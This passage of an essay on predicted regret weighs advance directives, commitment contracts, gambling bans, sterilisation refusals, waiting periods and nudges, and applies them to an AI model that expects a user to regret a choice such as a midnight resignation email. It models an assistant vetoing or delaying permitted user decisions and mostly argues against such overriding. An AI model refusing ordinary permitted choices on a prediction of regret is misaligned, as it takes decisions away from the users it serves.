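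To tell a real change of mind from the start of an episode, they would look at how the person reached the decision. Suppose a man called Jack makes an appointment, explains that he no longer wants compulsory treatment and cancels his directive. He has clearly reconsidered. If he says this only after the police have arrested him and a friend has reported that he stopped taking his medication, he probably hasn't.

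This test is sensible because it doesn't assume that refusing treatment is irrational. But the argument from degrees of competence could justify overriding too many decisions. Most people are less competent than usual when they are tired, angry or in love, and they are still allowed to make decisions. The employee who wants to resign at midnight would probably decide better at noon. Standing and Lawlor avoid this result only because they require a severe illness, a history of relapse and a directive, and the employee has none of these.

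What the person has learned since signing also matters. *Consent in flux* (2026) discusses brain implant research, where a participant may agree beforehand to have the device removed and later want to keep it. The paper argues that her change of mind doesn't show she has become less autonomous, and that her later preference deserves substantial weight if she has capacity. She now knows what living with the implant is like. P already knew what mania and compulsory treatment were like when he wrote his directive, so his early refusal doesn't rest on new experience.

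Dutch law now gives more protection to patients with capacity. Doctors must respect such a patient's objection unless the patient's life is in danger or the patient poses a serious risk to others (Nauta and Meynen, 2025, *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*). A man with capacity who risked losing only his furniture could presumably refuse care.

P's directive seems a good enough reason to assess him early. He may resent the assessment, but it is over fairly quickly. If it shows that he can make the decision, the directive is a much weaker reason to detain him for weeks.

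### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

Someone who has clearly lost capacity still has feelings and wants. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about future-oriented consent) discussed such a case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, painted the same picture every day and seemed to read her mystery novels at random, but a medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

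Dworkin imagined that Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He thought that if she then caught pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure, doctors should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy things, but in his view she can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so the opinions she formed earlier still stand.

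Dworkin called this precedent autonomy. Gergel and Owen recount his example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions while competent, then pleads for one in a deranged state. Dworkin thought doctors should respect the earlier refusal.

Dresser replied in 1995 that doctors should treat Margo, because she is the one who will live or die and she is enjoying her life. Her earlier self may also have known little about dementia and imagined it as worse than it turned out to be. Some people don't think of their life as a story that needs the right ending. And if dementia has broken most of the psychological connections between Margo and her earlier self, it isn't obvious why her earlier self should have authority over her now. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) took a middle position, arguing that many people with dementia can still value things, even if they need help to act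 on those values, and that when they can, others should respect what they value now.

Dresser's arguments are stronger for Margo than they would be for P. Healthy people often misjudge what life with an illness is like, and Margo signed her document before she had experienced dementia. She will never recover enough to review it, and following it could kill her. P has been manic many times, will probably recover within weeks or months, and can then cancel the directive if he thinks it was a mistake.

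### The disability-rights objection

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects lack of capacity as a reason to override a person's decisions. In 2014 it called for an end to capacity assessments and involuntary treatment. On this view, people shouldn't lose the right to make decisions because of a disability, and a capacity test allows doctors to treat disagreement as a symptom.

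The Committee also supports advance planning. It says people should decide for themselves when their directives take effect, and this shouldn't depend on a capacity assessment. P could therefore choose when his directive takes effect, but the Committee wants to abolish the kind of treatment he wants.

Gergel and colleagues argue that their survey counts against the Committee's position, because so many people with bipolar disorder accept that illness impairs their decisions. A majority can't give up a right on behalf of those who disagree, but a voluntary directive affects only the people who write one. The objection therefore applies more to pressuring patients to sign than to letting them sign. Pressure is a serious worry because the clinician who helps write the directive may also have the power to detain the patient.

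### Savings accounts, cigarettes and the gym

Many people want to bind themselves even though they don't expect to lose capacity. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* (2026) argues that Ulysses contracts aren't justified in such cases. Some writers had proposed these contracts for people who receive animal organs, who would have to follow infection-control rules without being able to withdraw. The paper objects that these patients don't expect a period of impaired judgement.

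Gergel and Owen also reject the comparison between mania and weakness of will. Someone tempted to raid their Christmas savings still knows why they shouldn't, and a penalty or a friend might persuade them not to. P can't be persuaded this way in the middle of an episode. Force is therefore harder to justify for ordinary temptations, but milder methods might work.

Commitment contracts use such methods, and economists have tested several of them in the Philippines. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank that offered 710 customers an account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, except in an emergency. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 people (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among those offered the account, whether or not they opened it, than in the comparison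 group. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open one, as one would expect if they were aware of that bias.

Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account where they could deposit money for six months. Those who then passed a urine test got their money back, and the rest lost it to charity. Only 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer affected only those who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. Even so, about two-thirds of those who signed up failed and lost their deposits.

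Anett John (2020) found a similar problem with a savings plan in which customers promised regular payments and chose their own penalty for missing them. About 27% of those offered the plan accepted it. The plan raised savings on average, but 55% of those who accepted defaulted and lost money, often because they had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour.

This can happen to someone who knows about their present bias but underestimates it. In the earlier example, a task brought 10 units of discomfort today and 15 of benefit tomorrow, and someone who halved future payoffs needed a penalty of more than 5 to do it. Suppose they think they will count future payoffs at 0.6 of their value. They expect the task to feel worth −10 + 0.6 × 15, or −1, on the day. They expect a penalty of 2 to feel like a loss of 1.2, so they think it is large enough. When the day comes, they halve future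 payoffs, so the task feels worth −2.5 and the penalty feels like a loss of 1. They skip the task and pay the penalty, so they would have been better off without the contract.

Signing up for a commitment may not show that someone wants one. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 members of a gym contracts that paid them only if they went often enough over the next four weeks. Members could instead choose to receive the same amount however often they went. Many took the contracts, which made them exercise more. But about half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often when the researchers offered it. It is hard to see how both could be remedies for weak willpower. Some people may have misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or simply agreed to what was on offer.

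Unlike Ashraf and colleagues, Carrera and colleagues found little connection between taking a contract and having present bias. When they gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. They estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off on average.

### Gambling bans

Gambling self-exclusion is closer to Ulysses's arrangement, because someone else is supposed to refuse the person's later request. By 2025, more than half a million people had registered with GAMSTOP, the British scheme for online gambling.

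Self-exclusion seems to help gamblers, though not always by keeping them out of casinos. Sarah Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 113 people four to ten years after they had signed up for a lifetime ban from Missouri casinos. Most were gambling less and had fewer problems. But half of those who tried to enter a Missouri casino after signing up got in, so the researchers thought that enrolling had probably helped more than enforcement. The study had no comparison group, and people tend to sign up when their gambling is at its worst, so some would have improved anyway.

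Online bans have gaps too. In a Swedish survey of online gamblers, Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff (2020) found that 38% of those who had used the national self-exclusion register had gambled while excluded. The survey recruited people who had gambled online in the past year, so it would have missed many of those who had stopped. Still, a register that covers only licensed companies can't stop people from gambling with unlicensed ones.

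### Why these are firmer than a prediction

In each of these arrangements, the person chose a constraint, named what would trigger it and kept some way out. An assistant that expects a user to regret resigning has none of this to rely on.

| Arrangement | What the person chose | Trigger | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's directive, as Gergel and Owen propose it | Treatment he has had before | Signs he named, then a finding that he lacks capacity | Cancel it while he has capacity |
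| Locked savings account | No withdrawals | Asking for the money early | Reach the goal or have an emergency |
| Smoking deposit | Losing their own money | Failing a test after six months | Smoke and lose the deposit |
| GAMSTOP | A ban from licensed sites | Trying to gamble on one | Wait for the chosen period to end, then phone |
| Predicted regret about resigning | Nothing | The assistant's estimate | Whatever the assistant allows |

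The choice matters most, because it gives others permission as well as information. But the gym study shows that people sometimes agree to constraints they don't really want. Jessica's choice was more convincing than a quick signature because she had been ill several times, spent weeks on the document and discussed it with her family.

When the trigger is clear, nobody has to guess what the person will later regret. A bank can tell whether the chosen date has arrived, and a gambling company can check a register. Early signs of mania are much harder to judge, so P's directive needs a second step.

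Being able to cancel an earlier wish protects people who have really changed their minds. If cancelling is too easy, the constraint does nothing, but without a way to cancel, a person may be stuck with a mistake for life. It helps to let people cancel when they aren't under the influence they were worried about. The Russian nobleman left himself no such option, but P can cancel between episodes, and GAMSTOP's final 24-hour wait allows time for an urge to gamble to pass.

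The gambler who asked an assistant in January to keep them from gambling chose a constraint, which gives the assistant more reason to refuse the £200 deposit in March than a prediction of regret alone would. But the request left its terms open, so the assistant would have to make them up while arguing with the gambler about whether they apply.

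## What can an assistant do when it expects regret?

An assistant that expects a user to regret a choice can say so, ask whether they are sure, or suggest a short wait, and then do what the user decides. These responses do little harm if the prediction is wrong. A refusal can take the choice away from the user, so it needs a much stronger justification, such as the gambler's request to be stopped. The employee who wants to resign at midnight made no such request.

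### Between obeying and overriding

The table lists six responses to the midnight email, and what each costs a user who would never have regretted sending it.

| Response | Example | Cost if the user wouldn't have regretted it |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Mention the unread message about the manager leaving on Friday | A few seconds |
| Ask once | Offer to send it now or at eight in the morning | One answer and perhaps some irritation |
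| Require a second confirmation | Show the email again and wait for another tap | An extra step |
| Delay | Send it in ten minutes unless the user cancels | The wait, which matters if there is a deadline |
| Make it reversible | Draft a request to talk about leaving instead | A weaker message than they wanted |
| Decline to help | Leave the user to send it themselves | Some effort, or the choice itself if there is no other way to send it |

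Informing the user helps only if they are missing a fact. A second confirmation catches slips, but people learn to tap through it if the assistant asks every time. A delay the user can't skip overrides them if they have said "now", unless they chose the delay beforehand, as with Mail Goggles.

An assistant can make many actions reversible, though it can't undo an email that someone has read. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for help deleting six months of promotional emails, and the assistant suggests archiving them instead so that the user can recover any they need. A user who wanted them gone loses almost nothing by archiving them.

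The effect of declining depends on who else can do the task. The employee can open their own email and press "send". But if only the assistant has the password to an account, the user can't do the task without it.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose users make 1,000 decisions and will regret 200 of them. An assistant that flags 70% of those and 20% of the rest will give 140 correct warnings and 160 false alarms, and will miss 60 decisions that users regret. More than half of its warnings are false alarms because users make four times as many decisions they won't regret. If users regretted only 50 of the 1,000, the same assistant would give 35 correct warnings and 190 false alarms.

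To compare a delay with a veto, suppose that someone loses 100 points when a good choice is blocked and 2 points when any choice is briefly delayed. Suppose also that half of the people who would regret their choice change their minds during the delay. Delaying all 300 flagged decisions then prevents 70 regrets, and people lose 600 points in total. Vetoing them prevents all 140 regrets, but the other 160 people lose 16,000 points in total. The table shows the net benefit of each option, depending on how bad a regret is.

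| Value of preventing one regret | Delay | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | +2,900 | −9,000 |
| 150 points | +9,900 | +5,000 |
| 250 points | +16,900 | +19,000 |

At 150 points, a veto is better than obeying but worse than a delay. It becomes the best option only above 220 points, when a regret is more than twice as bad as losing a good choice. An assistant that compared a veto only with obeying would therefore veto too often.

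These figures still make the veto look better than it is. They exclude any resentment at being overruled, which the 140 may feel too, and are based on the assumption that everyone who regrets a choice would have been happier without it. But they also depend on how many people change their minds during the delay. If only one in ten did, the veto would become the best option at about 122 points.

### When doctors predict regret

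Doctors face a similar decision when a young woman asks to be sterilised. She usually has full decision-making capacity, but the doctor may expect her to want children later.

The best-known figures come from the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST), which followed women for up to 14 years. Susan Hillis and colleagues (1999) estimated that 20.3% of women sterilised at 30 or younger expressed regret within that time, compared with 5.9% of those sterilised after 30. *Robot-Assisted Tubal Reanastomosis after Sterilization*, which gives the same figures, cautions that the sample wasn't representative.

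Newer surveys do use representative samples, but they measure desire for reversal rather than regret. In *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023*, Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues (2026) found that 21.3% of sterilised women definitely or probably wanted a reversal in 2022–23, down from 26.8% in 2006–10. In the surveys up to 2019, women sterilised at 30 or younger had about twice the odds of wanting one. A woman can want a reversal because she has a new partner and still think she made the right decision at the time.

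Regret also varies between countries. In India's national surveys, it was only about 6 to 7%, according to *Sterilization regret in India*.

Suppose a doctor refused sterilization to every woman aged 30 or under. Based on the CREST figures, 1,000 refusals would prevent about 203 regrets and turn away 797 women who would never have reported any. That is nearly four wrong predictions of regret for every correct one, compared with about one for the imaginary assistant.

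Having no children predicts regret even less reliably. In the surveys up to 2019, Chiang and colleagues found that childless women had far higher odds of wanting a reversal, but they made up less than 1% of the sterilised group. Among the younger women in CREST, those who had never given birth were the least likely to express regret, at 6.3%.

Doctors seem to act on predictions of regret. Ryan Lawrence and colleagues (2011) asked American gynaecologists about hypothetical patients who wanted to be sterilised. The doctors were more likely to discourage a woman if she was 26 rather than 36, or if her husband disagreed. Discouraging a woman isn't refusing her, but her husband's disagreement is a poor reason to do either, because it shows what he wants, not what she will want later.

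The best case for refusing begins with how hard sterilization is to undo. Among the women in Chiang and colleagues' surveys who wanted a reversal, only 0.6% had had one. A coil or an implant prevents pregnancy about as well and leaves the choice open, so the woman loses less by being refused than it first appears. She can also ask again in five years. And the doctor would be performing the surgery, which is a bigger step than not stopping someone from making a mistake.

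But even in the younger group, roughly four in five women don't express regret. A woman who is refused sterilisation and can't tolerate other methods may end up with a pregnancy she didn't want, which can't be undone either. A doctor who refuses because of her age also ignores the reasons she has given. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised in 2017 that doctors may ethically sterilise young, childless women who ask for it, and should try to avoid paternalism as well as patients' regret.

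Some causes of regret can also be fixed without a refusal. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of people who had read the government's consent form still thought sterilisation was reversible. In another, 28.6% of sterilised patients said they hadn't discussed the alternatives with their clinician.

*Facteurs déterminants le regret après ligature tubaire* (Boufettal, Mahdaoui and Samouh, 2014) covers 52 sterilised women in Morocco, 25 of whom regretted the operation. Only five of them regretted it because they wanted more children, while twelve gave religious reasons, six had pelvic pain, and two had since learned of other kinds of contraception. Three-quarters of the 52 hadn't known about the possible complications. This is a very small study, but a doctor who asked only whether each woman would want a baby later would have missed most of the regret in it.

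*Evaluation of Influencing Factors on Tubal Sterilization Regret* also found a link between regret and counselling before the operation. The case for refusing is therefore much weaker once a woman understands that sterilisation is permanent and has considered the alternatives. If she still wants it, the doctor's only reason to expect regret is that it is more common among women of her age, which she also knows.

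### Does waiting help?

Patients in the US with publicly funded insurance must sign a consent form at least 30 days before sterilisation. The government introduced the form in 1976 after learning that doctors had sterilised women against their will, so it was a response to coercion rather than to patients changing their minds.

The wait can do harm. Andrea Thurman and Teresa Janecek (2010) studied women at a Texas hospital who asked for sterilisation after giving birth but didn't get it, for reasons that included missing paperwork. About 47% were pregnant again within a year, compared with 22% of women who hadn't asked for sterilisation.

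It isn't clear that the 30-day wait reduces regret. After adjusting for age, income and other differences, Chiang and colleagues found that women with public insurance such as Medicaid were about as likely to want a reversal as those with private insurance, who don't face the federal wait. But this is weak evidence, because the surveys recorded women's insurance at the time of the interview, which may have been years after the operation.

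Waiting periods seem to change few decisions that people have already thought about. Sarah Roberts and colleagues (2016) followed women in Utah, where the law required 72 hours between an information visit and an abortion. Three weeks after that visit, 86% of the women the researchers reached had gone ahead with the abortion, and 8% no longer wanted one. The average wait was eight days, so a short compulsory delay can grow when people have to arrange another appointment.

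Delays may have more effect when people act on impulse. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) compared US states before and after changes to their laws on buying handguns, and estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7 to 11%. Buyers could still get the gun a few days later, but by then the crisis had presumably passed for some of them.

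None of these waiting-period studies measured whether people who waited regretted their decisions less. They do suggest that a delay would help the employee who is angry at midnight more than it would help the charity worker, who has been thinking about resigning for months. The predicted change in the charity worker's values is five years away, so waiting until morning would achieve nothing.

### Better off in whose judgement?

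An assistant can also influence a decision without delaying it. If it lists "send at eight" above "send now", more people will probably choose eight. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this a nudge, a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options or making them much more costly. They think a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves".

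Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets this as a hypothetical test. A nudge passes if the person, after being nudged, would approve of it given all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think, and no biases or lapses in reasoning. They must approve of the nudge itself, not just its result.

The test leaves open what counts as a bias. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension and a nudge would raise this to £200. If they care little about their retired self, they may disapprove of the nudge even after careful thought. The result then depends on whether caring so little about the future is an error that the test should remove or just one of their preferences.

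The problem is harder when a nudge changes the values someone uses to judge it. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone prefers to remain childless but would come to love an adopted child. If the government nudged them into adopting, they would approve afterwards, but only because adopting had changed their values. Requiring approval both before and after would not be enough, because someone might want to adopt, value their life much less once they became a parent, and still slightly prefer parenthood to being childless. They would approve both times, even though they would have been better off without the child.

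Pettigrew's solution is to apply the test to a weighted average of the person's present and future values. The table shows his numbers for the two would-be parents.

| | Values now: childless / parent | Values after adopting: childless / parent |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant, then happy | 12 / 8 | 4 / 128 |
| Eager, then unhappy | 120 / 128 | 8 / 12 |

Both people would keep their present values if they remained childless. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 for the reluctant person and remaining childless scores 12, so the nudge passes. For the eager person, parenthood scores 99 and remaining childless scores 120, so the nudge fails.

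The second result seems right, but the first is hard to accept. The test favours parenthood for the reluctant person unless their present self gets more than about 97% of the weight, because 128 is so large. Someone who gave their future self only 4% would still count as favouring a nudge towards a life they don't currently want. Pettigrew lets people give no weight to future values they find morally abhorrent, but that exception wouldn't cover love for one's child. An assistant using this test could nudge people towards almost anything they would become devoted to.

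It would also need to know the weights. Pettigrew suggests inferring them from what people say and how they have chosen before, but he accepts that many people have never settled on any. An assistant can at least ask, and it can be open about what it does. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, people found nudges on their own behaviour more acceptable when they could see how the nudges worked. On average, they rejected only hidden nudges about money. An assistant that lists eight o'clock first could therefore say that it did so because the email sounds angry.

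### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules relevant to predicted regret. The table compares Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude with the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing with the user | Voice concerns, then respect decisions about their own life | Push back politely, then respect the final decision |
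| Long-term wellbeing | Give it weight, without being paternalistic | Help with long-term goals, but don't pursue any that the instructions don't state or logically require |
| Unrequested actions | Point out other bugs in the user's code, but don't necessarily fix them | Keep to the agreed scope and ask before going beyond it |
| Unclear or mistaken requests | Ask if there is genuine ambiguity | Ask before taking any potentially costly action |

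The two sets of rules would probably give the same result for the midnight email. The assistant could say that the user sounds upset and ask whether to wait until morning. If the user still said "now", it should send the email.

They differ more in how they reach that result. OpenAI relies on a chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them, and on limits to what the assistant may do unasked. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compares the assistant to a consultant who does only the work the client has agreed to. Under the 2025 rules, the assistant must also never refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it, so it couldn't decline to send the email just because it expected regret.

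Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about a user's long-term flourishing, and to encourage reliance on itself only where the user would endorse this on reflection. Claude is supposed to avoid imposing its own idea of a good life by drawing on what people generally recognise as care, such as honesty and support for someone's growth, and on what they resent, such as moralising and manipulation. This rules out scaring the employee into staying. It is less helpful on whether to mention the anger at all, since one user would find that caring and another preachy.

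OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since then, and reorganised it around five values on 29 October 2026. One of these is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent. The new version also explains how memories of past conversations should inform the model's view of what someone wants. If a user once regretted an angry email, the assistant might reasonably mention it the next time they write one.

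Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Predicted regret is a difficult case, and the rules in the table don't specify how confident an assistant should be before it raises a concern, or how long a delay it may suggest.

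Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, because rules can't cover every situation. But Askell and colleagues accept that firm rules make more sense when mistakes are serious or when individual judgement may not be reliable enough. Overriding people to spare them regret seems to meet both conditions, since an assistant's predictions will often be wrong and a mistake can take away someone's choice.
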